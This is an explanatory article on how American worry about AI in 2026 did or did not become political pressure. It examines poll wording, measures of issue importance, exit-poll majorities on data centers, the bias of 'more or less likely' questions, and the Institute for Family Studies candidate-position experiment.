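# AI Risk Concern in Voting and Political Behavior

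## How public opinion becomes political pressure

Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work people normally do, such as writing text, making images or making decisions, became a visible subject of American election campaigns in 2026. By then, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them and that government should regulate it more. A majority can want something for years without acting on it, so these answers don't show whether the worry changes people's political behavior, such as how they vote, which candidates and messages they favor, and whether they call a legislator or sign a petition.

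The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) covers 2,830 likely voters in ten U.S. House districts that either party could win. In January 2026, 81% of them wanted regulatory guardrails on AI and 8% wanted no regulation. The institute favors public oversight of AI and has a sister organization that campaigns for it, and its question offered no regulation at all as the alternative to guardrails, which makes a majority for guardrails easier to get. University polls have also found majorities, however. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reported that 76% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% thought so and another 26% chose "about the right amount". The University of Maryland's Program for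 Public Consultation surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts for *Common Ground 2026* (2026) and found that Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed on an active federal role. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, found that the majority held even when registered voters were given the usual counterargument that strict rules might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

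A candidate in a toss-up district seems to have a strong reason to offer what four in five voters want, because a small shift in votes decides the seat. Whether the candidate gains from doing so depends on what happens between voters answering a survey and a law being passed.

### The steps from a survey answer to a law

Public concern about AI risk has to pass through several steps to affect policy, and pressure can be lost at each one. A person has to hold a view, give it weight against other concerns, and see a difference between the candidates. They then have to change their vote or contact an official. The official has to notice, and enough officials have to act to change policy.

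Research on issue voting covers the part of this chain that ends in a vote. *Issue Voting* (Meier and Campbell, 1979) lists six conditions that must all hold before anyone can say that an issue decided a vote. The candidates must take different positions on the issue, and the voter must care about it, have a position on it, know where the candidates stand, vote for the candidate whose position is closer, and have held that position before choosing a candidate. Meier and Campbell tested these conditions on registered voters around Syracuse, New York, interviewing them three times during the 1972 presidential campaign between Richard Nixon and George McGovern.

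Survey respondents who have never thought about AI policy will still pick an option, and may pick another when the wording changes, so some answers don't reflect real views. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of likely voters chose to ban a local data center when the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and the ban lost. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI was more stable, with majorities of 59% to 78% across eight wordings.

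For a view to become political pressure, voters must also give the issue weight. Issue importance is how much weight a voter gives an issue compared with others, regardless of which side the voter takes. Someone can sincerely want AI regulated and still vote entirely on the price of groceries. AI ranks low when people have to choose among issues. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21% put it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation.

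An issue public is the minority of people who care enough about an issue to follow it and act on it. *Issue Publics* (Ryan and Ehlinger 2023) traces the idea to a neglected passage by the political scientist Philip Converse and describes such a group as voters whose attitudes on one topic have crystallized. Meier and Campbell measured issue publics in one metropolitan area during the 1972 election. They counted voters as members if the issue mattered to them, their position stayed on the same side between interviews, and they both placed the two candidates correctly and saw some difference between them. On the average issue, 21.2% of voters qualified, ranging from 6.8% on political corruption to 36.8% on Vietnam. When Meier and Campbell required strong, certain and very stable answers, the average fell to 2.7%. Under the looser test, however, 81% of voters qualified on at least one issue,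 so most could cast an issue vote on something. These results can't predict the size of the issue public for AI, and Meier and Campbell thought the 1972 election was perhaps the most issue-centered in recent memory, which made it a favorable case for finding issue voters. For a candidate deciding whether to talk about AI, the size of its issue public matters more than the 81% who want AI guardrails.

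Concern about AI does not help voters choose between candidates who sound alike on the issue. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas had she won the 2024 presidential election. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share to give that answer for any of the eight areas.

Even a voter who gets past these obstacles may vote as before, perhaps because the candidate with the better AI policy belongs to the wrong party or because the voter already supported that candidate. People can also pick a candidate first and then adopt the candidate's positions. In Meier and Campbell's study of Syracuse voters, early choice of candidate predicted later views of the candidates on the issues better than early views predicted later choice. Meier and Campbell did not conclude that issues had no effect, since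 most voters had made up their minds before the interviews began. Among those still undecided in September, 55% voted for the candidate their issue views favored, 30% voted the other way and 15% did not vote. A poll in which supporters of AI regulation prefer pro-regulation candidates is therefore little evidence that AI changed their votes. To establish that, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have done without the issue.

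The other route is contacting an official. Officials can receive a few hundred calls or letters at any time, and nobody has to change a vote to make or send one. But most people who hold an opinion never tell an official about it, so their opinion creates no pressure this way.

Officials are often wrong about what their voters think. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional aides to estimate opinion in their own districts or states on five policies, including gun control and the minimum wage. Compared with survey data, the aides misjudged their constituents on all five, often thinking them more conservative than they were. In an experiment within the same survey, aides considered correspondence from businesses more representative of local opinion than correspondence from ordinary constituents. Only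 101 aides took part, under a tenth of those invited. But Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that state legislative politicians also overestimated their constituents' conservatism, based on surveys that gathered 3,765 politicians' perceptions across nine issues. They suspected that this bias came partly from who contacts politicians. Neither study dealt with AI. If the pattern applies there too, a legislator might not know that voters want guardrails, even in a district where four in five do.

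The difference between what most people say they want and what governments enact, called the opinion–policy gap, is wide on ordinary issues. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with law on 39 state policies and found that policy matched the majority only about half the time, although it did respond to opinion. Individual legislators do a little better. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared legislators' votes with their districts' votes on the same laws, which citizens had forced onto the ballot after the legislature passed them. Across 4,192 votes on 33 laws, legislators sided with their district's majority 66% of the time. Matsusaka regards this as a low estimate, because the laws citizens challenge are likely to be ones on which legislators departed from what their voters wanted. When legislators' ideology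 conflicted with their district's view, they voted with their ideology 72% of the time.

Matsusaka also found that legislators from competitive seats were no more likely than others to vote with the majority. If that holds for AI, a close race alone will not make a politician in a toss-up district follow the 81%. Prominence might help. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a study of state immigration and health policy, found that on prominent issues, states were more likely to move toward the majority when it was more lopsided. Support for AI regulation is lopsided, but the issue is less clearly prominent.

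### The different worries called "AI"

Pollsters often ask about AI as a single issue, but respondents may have different concerns in mind. They may be thinking of a catastrophe, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or that its makers can no longer control, or of jobs, chatbots' effects on children, or electricity bills. Some are thinking of a data center planned nearby, a warehouse-sized building full of servers that run AI. Others object to the power of AI companies.

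Even a survey question meant to separate people's worries about AI can combine several of them in one answer. In Navigator Research's October survey, the most common choice, which 44% placed among their top two concerns, covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Someone worried about scam calls and someone afraid of human extinction would choose the same answer.

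When pollsters ask about different AI concerns separately, the answers differ. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned about their own. General concern about AI ranged only from 72% to 82% across generations, while expectations of fewer jobs ranged more widely, from 57% of people born before 1946 to 81% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008). Quinnipiac also found that 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education. This was the poll's closest question to harm to children, though the two are only loosely related.

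Opposition to data centers is the easiest case to misread as concern about AI itself. Quinnipiac's respondents opposed a data center in their own community by 65% to 24%. When the pollsters offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% accepted electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these reasons concerns what AI does, and a resident could give the same ones for opposing an aluminum smelter. Distrust of the companies is a separate matter. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans do not trust big technology companies at all to develop data centers in society's best interest. A somewhat smaller share, 59%, had no trust at all in the national government, which would do the regulating.

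Questions about losing control of AI draw the least partisan answers. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, with a five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, though people tend to agree with agree-or-disagree statements whatever their subject. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers, but diverged over environmental harm.

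Evidence that voters have one worry about AI is not evidence that they have another. Residents who vote down a data center may want cheaper electricity and have no opinion on whether the government should test AI models for weapons risks. A candidate's win on a promise to protect jobs does not show what voters think about either issue. These concerns also call for different remedies from different officials, ranging from a county board to Congress. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quotes Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group. He expected AI to reach voters mainly through worker protection and data centers, including electricity prices, and did not list catastrophe.

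### Where the pressure can be applied

For most offices, American voters first choose each party's nominee in a primary, then choose between the nominees in the general election. Primaries usually draw fewer voters, and the candidates share a party, so voters cannot choose by party. A small group of voters who care strongly about one issue is therefore more likely to decide a primary than a general election.

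Midterms are the general elections held halfway through a president's four-year term. They fill every seat in the House, about a third of the Senate and many state offices, and voters tend to use them to judge the president. Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, and CBS News (2026) identified discontent over the economy as the main force behind the result, based on its exit polls.

An exit poll is a survey of people who have just voted. Interviewers stand outside randomly selected polling places, approach voters at a fixed interval, such as every fifth or ninth, and hand them a short confidential questionnaire. Many Americans now vote early or by mail and never pass an interviewer, so for 2026 the survey firm SSRS ran a broader Voter Poll. ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) explains that SSRS contacted likely voters online and by text, email, phone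 and postcard, checked afterwards whether and how they had voted, and added traditional exit interviews in some states. According to SSRS (2026), the poll merged two rival operations and brought the main television networks and the Associated Press together for the first general election in a decade. Differences between the 2024 and 2026 results may partly reflect the new method.

AI-related money enters elections mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI fall into a light-regulation camp and a pro-regulation camp, named here for the policies they want because AI company money funds both. The largest early entrant was Leading the Future, which favors light regulation. GZERO Media reported that the group had raised $125 million to work against pro-regulation candidates in both parties,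 and that its backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

States can pass their own AI laws while Congress debates, so much of the fighting has been over preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing such laws. President Trump has signed executive orders meant to curb state rules in favor of a light national framework. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 16% of likely voters said they would bar states from regulating AI, half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20% would let them continue indefinitely. Preemption also matters when measuring political pressure, because the federal government can override a state law that a campaign helped pass.

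Local ballot measures let residents vote directly on a policy, such as whether to allow a data center, largely without relying on candidates to represent their views or legislators to notice them. Residents vote on an exact text with real consequences, usually after a public debate. Matsusaka notes that early polls on ballot measures predict the final vote poorly, so the results can show how people act on an opinion when their vote has consequences. But they show this only for the question on the ballot, which in local AI politics has usually been about land, water and power lines.

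## How important AI is to voters, and why surveys disagree

In the autumn of 2026, surveys put the share of American voters who considered AI an important issue at anywhere from 1% to more than half. The lowest figure came from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). The magazine Reason reported that 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Yet more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

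Chance cannot produce a gap that wide. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reports results from the television networks' national poll, which had about 79,500 respondents on some questions and about 39,500 on others. In samples that large, random error moves a percentage by about a point at most. The surveys' results differ because their questions named different subjects and allowed different kinds of answers.

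### What the surveys asked about

Cygnal's option was "AI", while NBC and the exit pollsters named AI data centers, a narrower subject. A voter who opposes a nearby data center might skip "AI" on Cygnal's list but pick the data center option on NBC's. A voter who fears that companies will lose control of their AI systems might do the reverse. The majority in the exit poll therefore does not show that most voters were thinking about AI risk.

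The pollsters also asked about different kinds of importance. NBC's question was about the country, while Cygnal's and the exit poll's were about the respondent's own vote. A voter can think data centers are the country's worst problem and still choose a candidate for other reasons, perhaps because both candidates oppose data centers.

Cygnal's 1% is the least reliable of the three figures. Buchanan gave it during a webinar, and Mills's account of the event includes neither the question wording nor the number of respondents. The phrase "bottom option" suggests that respondents chose from a fixed list. If that list had a separate entry for data centers, voters angry about them would have chosen it, leaving fewer to choose "AI."

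Many other poll results on AI from the campaign measure which side people take, not how much weight they give the issue. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, found that 52% called new data centers bad for the country, including 32% who called them very bad. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that midterm voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by a double-digit margin. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Cygnal's respondents put AI last among their reasons for voting, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

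### What each question format can detect

Pollsters measure issue importance in at least five ways. One is the most-important-issue question, in which people name or pick the one issue that matters most to them or to the country.

In the open-ended version, people answer in their own words and the pollster sorts the answers into categories. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,381 registered voters a question like this in early October. With no list to remind people of issues, this version picks up what is already on their minds, but it misses concerns they don't think of in the few seconds they spend on the question. Many also answer with something other than an issue. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) surveyed 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator Research and asked what message they were trying to send with their vote. The most common answers were calls for change (27%) and opposition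 to Trump (24%). Sorting the answers also introduces errors. The pollster can reasonably file "my electric bill, because of that data center" under energy, the cost of living or AI.

The pick-one version gives respondents a list, so they consider every issue on it at least briefly. It counts only the people who put an issue first. Someone who ranks the issue second is counted the same as someone who has never heard of it, so the result reveals little about an issue that many people care about moderately. A few leading issues also take most of the answers. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, 84% chose threats to democracy (28%), the economy (27%), immigration (16%) or healthcare (13%), leaving 16% for all other issues.

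Because the shares must add up to 100%, an issue's share can fall without anyone caring less about it. Emerson's figure for the economy dropped from 38% to 27% between June and July, while threats to democracy rose from 18% to 28%. Some voters probably started ranking another issue above the economy, since it's unlikely that a tenth of all voters stopped worrying about it in a month.

Results also depend on how a pollster divides up its list of issues. In an NBC News poll from the autumn of 2025, which *Midterm Vote Motivations* (2025) summarizes, 26% of voters said protecting constitutional rights was the most important issue for their 2026 vote, 23% said protecting democracy, 16% said the cost of living, and 10% said the cost of health care premiums. A single item for both costs would have tied for first place, and a single item for constitutional rights and democracy would have drawn nearly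 half of voters. A pollster could easily split AI into data centers, jobs, children's safety and catastrophic risk, and each would look less important to voters than AI as a whole.

Less pressing issues get more mentions when surveys let people pick several. Xu and colleagues let voters choose the five issues that mattered most to their vote for Congress. Inflation and the cost of living led with 60%, followed by jobs and the economy (39%), healthcare (34%), Social Security and Medicare (33%), government corruption (33%) and immigration (30%). AI was not among these six. But they account for only 229 of the 500 percentage points available if every voter used all five choices, so an issue can still get a sizable share without being anyone's first concern. In Navigator's October survey, about a fifth of respondents put AI in their top five. The weakness of this format is that a fifth choice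 counts as much as a first, and some people fill their last places with whatever on the list sounds serious.

The fourth format is ranking by repeated comparison. The pollster shows people two or a few issues at a time, asks which matters most, and repeats this with different combinations. A list of 39 issues contains 741 possible pairs, too many for one person, so the pollster spreads them over thousands of respondents and combines the answers into one ranking. This separates issues that would all get 0% or 1% on a pick-one question, and it can show a minor issue becoming more important to people long before anyone puts it first.

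In early 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, published *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, which ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. AI's importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue, but an issue near the bottom has more room to rise than one near the top. A rank also does not show how far apart the issues are, and ranks that combine everyone's answers hide small, committed groups. If 3% of people rank an issue first and everyone else ranks it last, it will win only 3% of its comparisons with other issues, while an issue that everyone ranks 20th of 39 will win half. The second issue looks far more important, although nobody is likely to base their vote on it.

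The last format is the factor question, which asks how much one named issue mattered to a vote without comparing it with other issues. The exit poll asked about data centers this way. Such a question measures how many voters had an issue in mind, including those who would rank it third or tenth. But it overstates how much the issue mattered, because naming an issue suggests that it should matter and respondents can call it a major factor without ranking it above any other. According to Reason, the exit poll majority also combines voters who called data centers crucial with those who called them a major factor, so the total doesn't show how many gave the stronger answer.

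Question format affects results even for a major issue like the economy. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which people rated issues one at a time, much as in a factor question. In that survey, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their midterm vote. Three months earlier, 27% chose it in Emerson's pick-one question, roughly a third of the Pew figure. For AI data centers, the share fell from more than half in the exit poll to 3% in NBC's poll, about a twentieth. The comparison is rough because the four surveys differed in wording, timing and sample. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that format explains only part of the drop for data centers, which mattered to many voters but were the top issue for very few.

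### How one electorate can produce both 3% and 56%

These figures can all be true at once, as in an imagined electorate of 1,000 voters. Thirty of them care more about AI data centers than about any other issue. Another 170 rank data centers among their top five concerns, but not first. Another 360 rank them lower but would call them a major factor if a pollster asked about them. The other 440 consider them a minor factor or not a factor at all.

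Suppose also that 20 of the 30 most committed voters, asked to answer in their own words, would complain about their electricity bills, and that the pollster would count these answers as being about the cost of living. The same 1,000 people would then give four different results.

| Question | Voters who count | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Those who mention data centers unprompted | 10 | 1% |
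| Pick one | Those who put data centers first | 30 | 3% |
| Pick five | Those who have data centers in their top five | 30 + 170 | 20% |
| Factor | Those who call data centers a major factor | 30 + 170 + 360 | 56% |

Nobody in this electorate has changed their mind or answered dishonestly. Each question draws the line in a different place.

In a second electorate, 30 voters might put data centers first while the other 970 do not care about them. The pick-one question would still give 3%, but so would the factor question. A candidate who praised data centers would annoy 30 people there, compared with as many as 560 in the first electorate. Campaigns can use the pick-one result to estimate how many people might organize, donate or vote on the issue alone, and the factor result to estimate how many would notice a candidate whose position they dislike.

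Neither figure shows how many votes the issue changed. Of the 560 voters in the first electorate, 540 might have chosen the same candidate anyway, or only 400, so the issue could have moved 20 votes or 160 without changing the table. Even the 30 most committed voters may all be loyal partisans. A few votes can decide a very close race, and on the morning after the midterms ABC News had the Mississippi Senate candidates only dozens of votes apart. But importance questions don't identify the voters through whom an issue decides such a race, those who would otherwise have voted differently or stayed home.

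### Whether stated importance predicts votes

Political scientists disagree about how much we can infer about behavior from any of these answers. Much of the older research relied on the "most important problem" question, in which pollsters such as Gallup ask people to name the biggest problem facing the country. Wlezien (2005) argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that this question mixes up how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it currently is. A voter might care just as much about unemployment when it is low as when it is high, but will name it as a problem only when it is high.

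If more people name AI as the country's biggest problem, it could still carry no more weight in how they vote. A low share could also miss people's concern about harms that haven't happened yet. Blue Rose found that 79% of Americans were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, while 56% were concerned that AI would cost them or a family member a job within a year. People who expect the harm later, or who mainly fear a future catastrophe, have little reason to call AI the country's biggest problem today.

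Another approach is to ask people how important an issue is to them personally. Krosnick (1990) did this in *Government Policy and Citizen Passion*, which describes a public divided into many small issue publics, with most citizens belonging to only a few. People who considered an issue personally important held more stable opinions on it, and those opinions had more influence on which candidates they preferred. On this account, a voter's opinion on AI would strongly affect their vote if AI mattered to them personally, but would otherwise have almost no effect.

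In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison (2020) questioned whether an issue's stated importance multiplies its effect on vote choice. If it did, people who call an issue important should be clearly more likely than others to choose the candidate who agrees with them on it. They found that stated importance made barely any difference. People may call an issue important because they feel strongly about it, because it is in the news, or because a responsible citizen is supposed to care about it, without using it to choose between candidates.

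The two positions are closer than they look. Krosnick's argument is about small groups with intense and lasting commitments, which can be hard to identify from survey answers. A majority that calls data centers a major factor is too large to be such a group and must include many people with only a slight interest in the subject.

Party loyalty is another reason to doubt that the exit poll majority voted on data centers. In ABC News' results, 98% of Democrats and 93% of Republicans voted for their own party's House candidates, and independents made up only a third of voters. Even if every independent had called data centers a major factor, the rest of the majority would have been partisans, most of whom would probably have voted the same way regardless of AI. Voters may also accept any reason that fits the choice they just made. Xu and colleagues found that 93% of people who voted for House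 Democrats cited inflation and the cost of living as a reason. When nearly everyone on one side accepts a reason, their answers don't show which of them it persuaded.

Survey ratings of AI's importance are better evidence of attention to AI than of its effect on votes. They can show that AI data centers had become a familiar campaign subject by November 2026, which Reason says they were not in 2024. Estimating how many votes that attention changed requires other evidence, such as experiments or comparisons between similar races.

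### AI as part of the cost of living

Some analysts think the low figures miss voters who worry about AI but describe it as a worry about money. Reason makes this argument about data centers. Voters object to them mainly because they may raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the most common top concern in the same NBC poll that put data centers at 3%, so some of the anger about data centers may have been counted under prices. Blue Rose claims more broadly that voters see AI and the affordability crisis as one threat from an economy already rigged for the elite.

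Some polling supports this. In Quinnipiac's spring poll, most opponents of data centers agreed that electricity costs were a reason for their opposition, and Blue Rose found that 72% of Americans were concerned that AI would drive down wages for people like them. Some voters may also choose "jobs and the economy" as a top issue because they worry about AI. Xu and colleagues found that 47% of younger voters put that issue in their top five, compared with 27% of voters over 65. Quinnipiac had found that young people were the most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But young people have more of their working lives ahead of them and would probably care more about jobs even if AI did not exist.

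A larger gap in the argument is that Blue Rose presents no question about whether people connect AI with the cost of living. Its figures on affordability come from a December 2025 survey, and most of its figures on AI come from surveys in 2026. Finding that most people worry about prices and most people worry about AI does not show that they see the two as one problem, since worries that common would overlap heavily even if unrelated.

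Voters also have explanations other than AI for why life has become expensive. In the *National Pre-election Study*, 66% of likely voters said that gas prices were rising where they lived, which has no obvious connection to data centers. In NBC's poll, 3% of voters chose AI data centers, an option open to anyone who thought it described their complaint about prices better than "the cost of living" did. Data centers may still have contributed to the worry of those who chose the cost of living, but the result suggests that few of them saw data centers as the main reason for it.

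Questions that mention AI can also create some of the concern they measure. Blue Rose asked people whether they were concerned about a job loss in their family within a year, and 52% were. When the question specified a job loss caused by AI, 56% were. Anyone worried about losing a job to AI should also be worried about losing a job, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The four-point difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if mentioning AI prompted some people to worry about it.

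A pollster could test the argument more directly by randomly giving half the respondents a list of issues that includes AI data centers and the other half the same list without them. If people worried about data centers normally choose the cost of living, that option should lose more support than others when data centers are listed. A follow-up question could ask everyone who chose the cost of living to say in their own words what had become too expensive and why. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, but such a ranking doesn't show how much the categories overlap.

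Voters' reasons for opposing data centers would affect what politicians think they want. If a family objects to data centers because of its electricity bill, a candidate can win it over by promising that technology companies will pay for their own power, but that promise wouldn't change the AI systems the data centers run.

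## Whether voters say they would change their vote over AI

Pollsters can measure vote-switching intent by asking people how they would vote if a candidate took a given position on AI, rather than how important the issue is. Respondents favored candidates who support regulation even before AI was a visible campaign issue. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, a January 2024 survey of 1,021 voters, found that 76% preferred a local candidate who would regulate AI because its risks are so large, while 24% preferred one who would take a hands-off approach because the potential economic benefits are so significant. Among Republicans, 71% chose the candidate who would regulate.

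Those imaginary candidates had no party, no record and no position on anything else, and the two shares cover every voter, including any who would have ignored AI. Other answers in the poll suggest that many of the preferences were weak. Only 65% of voters wanted the government to regulate AI instead of letting companies regulate themselves, so at least 11% chose the pro-regulation candidate despite preferring self-regulation. Blaze Media's *Progressives tend to be tech optimists, but conservatives are wary* reports that 58% of college-educated voters considered a politician's stance on AI important in the 2024 election, while 57% of voters without a degree did not. The 36% of voters who were not sure whether they trusted Joe Biden or Donald Trump more on AI also couldn't have applied their preference to the presidential race.

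More recently, Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, written for the Rainey Center, a public policy organization, reported that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Someone who cares only about jobs could give that answer, as could someone who wants light regulation. Any candidate can also meet the demand by publishing a plan.

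### Why "more or less likely" questions exaggerate

Pollsters often ask whether a candidate's position would make people "more or less likely" to vote for that candidate. Graham and Coppock (2021) call this the change format in *Asking About Attitude Change*. They collected nearly 200 examples from American polls in 2017 and 2018, and the largest group concerned candidates' positions on issues.

To answer literally whether a candidate's position would change their vote, respondents have to compare how they would vote knowing the position with how they would vote without knowing it. They may instead answer an easier question, such as whether they like the position or the candidate. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution. A loyal Democrat who hears that a Democratic candidate wants to regulate AI companies may answer "more likely" to show approval, even if they were already certain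 to vote for that candidate.

Graham and Coppock open with a 2017 poll in Alabama, where the Republican Senate candidate Roy Moore faced allegations of sexual misconduct against underage women. When asked how the allegations affected their support, 29% of voters said they were more likely to support him. Few people can have liked Moore better because of the allegations. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway.

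They tested this reading with a less famous politician, Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. One group of respondents read a short biography that included the accusation, then said whether it made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In a separate group, half read the biography with the accusation and half read it without, and everyone rated their support for Cornish on a seven-point scale. Contrary to what the first group's answers suggested, the accusation mainly affected Republicans. It lowered their average rating by about 2 points but changed the Democratic average by only 0.02 points, presumably because Democrats had little support to withdraw.

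In 12 of 20 comparisons, the change format gave an effect in the opposite direction from the randomized experiment. Graham and Coppock recommend a counterfactual format, in which respondents first state their support knowing the information, then imagine how they would have answered without it. The difference between the two answers is the estimated effect. This format got the direction wrong in only 3 of the 20, so it is more reliable, but it can still mislead because people can misjudge what they would have thought.

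SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared the two formats on concern about COVID-19 after a new variant emerged. In the change format, 39% said they were more concerned, compared with 17% in the counterfactual format. The difference is in the direction Graham and Coppock would predict, though a lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

The evidence doesn't support applying a standard discount to polls about AI, such as halving every reported effect. When Graham and Coppock let people state their support for a candidate or policy before asking whether it would change, the share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points on average, but individual results varied widely. In *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the share of Republicans saying "more likely" about a politician who had endorsed Trump exceeded the share saying "less likely" by 54.1 points, or by only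 8.5 points if they had stated their support first. For a Republican who favored more charter schools, stating support first reduced this difference from 40.5 to 27.7 points. Among Democrats, neither difference changed by more than a point. Each of these groups had only 37 to 53 people, so the individual figures are rough.

### The Institute for Family Studies experiment

The most detailed test of candidates' AI positions comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a marriage and family think tank. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 voters, combining a national sample with larger samples in five Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and one swing state, Michigan.

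Toscano and Stone randomly assigned each respondent either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their own district in 2026, along with one position that the candidate held. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power generation for AI data centers. Respondents then said whether this position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

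Toscano and Stone calculated the net effect by subtracting the share answering "less likely" from the share answering "more likely." They sorted respondents by how they voted in 2024, or by ideology if they had not voted. They also grouped the states by Trump's share of the 2024 vote, classifying the 17 states with the highest share as red, the next 17 as purple, and the remaining 16 plus Washington, D.C., as blue.

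| Candidate's position | Democratic-aligned voters | Republican-aligned voters |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harms to children | Favorable | Favorable |
| Limits on state AI regulation | Strongly unfavorable | Close to neutral nationally; strongly unfavorable to Republican candidates in red states, favorable to them in blue states |
| Faster permits for data center power | Strongly unfavorable | Close to neutral nationally; slightly unfavorable at most in red states |

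Liability for harms to children was the only position that appealed to both sides. It is also the easiest to endorse, because the question mentioned no downside, such as higher prices or fewer products. Trump voters strongly favored Republican candidates who took the position, and Harris voters strongly favored Democratic ones. Response substitution would produce this pattern if people were partly expressing support for their own party.

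In the most striking result, red-state voters of both parties reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported preemption, meaning limits on state AI laws. Republican candidates in purple and blue states faced no such reaction. Democratic-aligned voters who say they are less likely to support a Republican probably weren't going to vote for one anyway, much like the Democrats who turned against Cornish. The reaction of Republican-aligned voters is harder to dismiss, since party loyalty should have pushed their answers the other way.

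Random assignment helps with part of the problem. The people who heard about preemption were on average like those who heard about liability, so a large gap between their answers must come from the positions themselves. If loyalty to a Republican candidate inflates the answers for every position by about the same amount, comparing positions within one party also removes much of that inflation. The order of the three positions is therefore better evidence than the size of any one net effect. But random assignment doesn't show whether disapproval would change a vote, because a red-state Republican who dislikes preemption can answer "less likely" and still prefer the Republican to any Democrat.

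Toscano and Stone also advise some skepticism about respondents' reports of vote-shifting, but argue that the experiment still gives causal estimates of how a position affects voters' view of a candidate. They are cautious about predicting electoral consequences because the results varied with voters' ideology, the candidate's party and the state.

The results are less certain when broken down this finely. Separating three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voters and three groups of states creates 36 groups, with about 170 respondents each on average. The net effect in a group that size has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, and with so many groups a few will look unusual by chance. Toscano and Stone had expected Trump voters in blue and purple states to stay with Republicans, but they introduced the three state groups only after noticing that Republicans in their six focus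 states differed from Republicans elsewhere. The pattern also doesn't divide neatly between red states and the rest, since Republican-aligned voters in Michigan, a purple state, were among the most willing to turn against candidates who supported preemption. A new survey that specified the red-state comparison in advance would show whether the penalty appears again.

The Institute for Family Studies had publicly opposed preemption before the survey, and its *Utah Poll* (2026) used responses from more than 500 Utah voters in the same December 2025 survey to defend a state AI safety bill that the White House opposed. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry. Those complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people who strongly dislike AI may see even balanced questions as favoring it.

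The Institute for Family Studies summarized its results more strongly than its data support. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* said that Trump voters in red states would vote against Republicans who pushed policies to speed up AI. The experiment provides evidence that these voters react negatively to preemption, but faster permits for data center power, the most direct way to speed up AI among the three positions, had at most a very small effect. Toscano and Stone also wrote that no pro-AI position wins votes for elected officials, although they found that Republicans in blue states favored Republican candidates who backed preemption.

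### What a candidate conjoint can and cannot show

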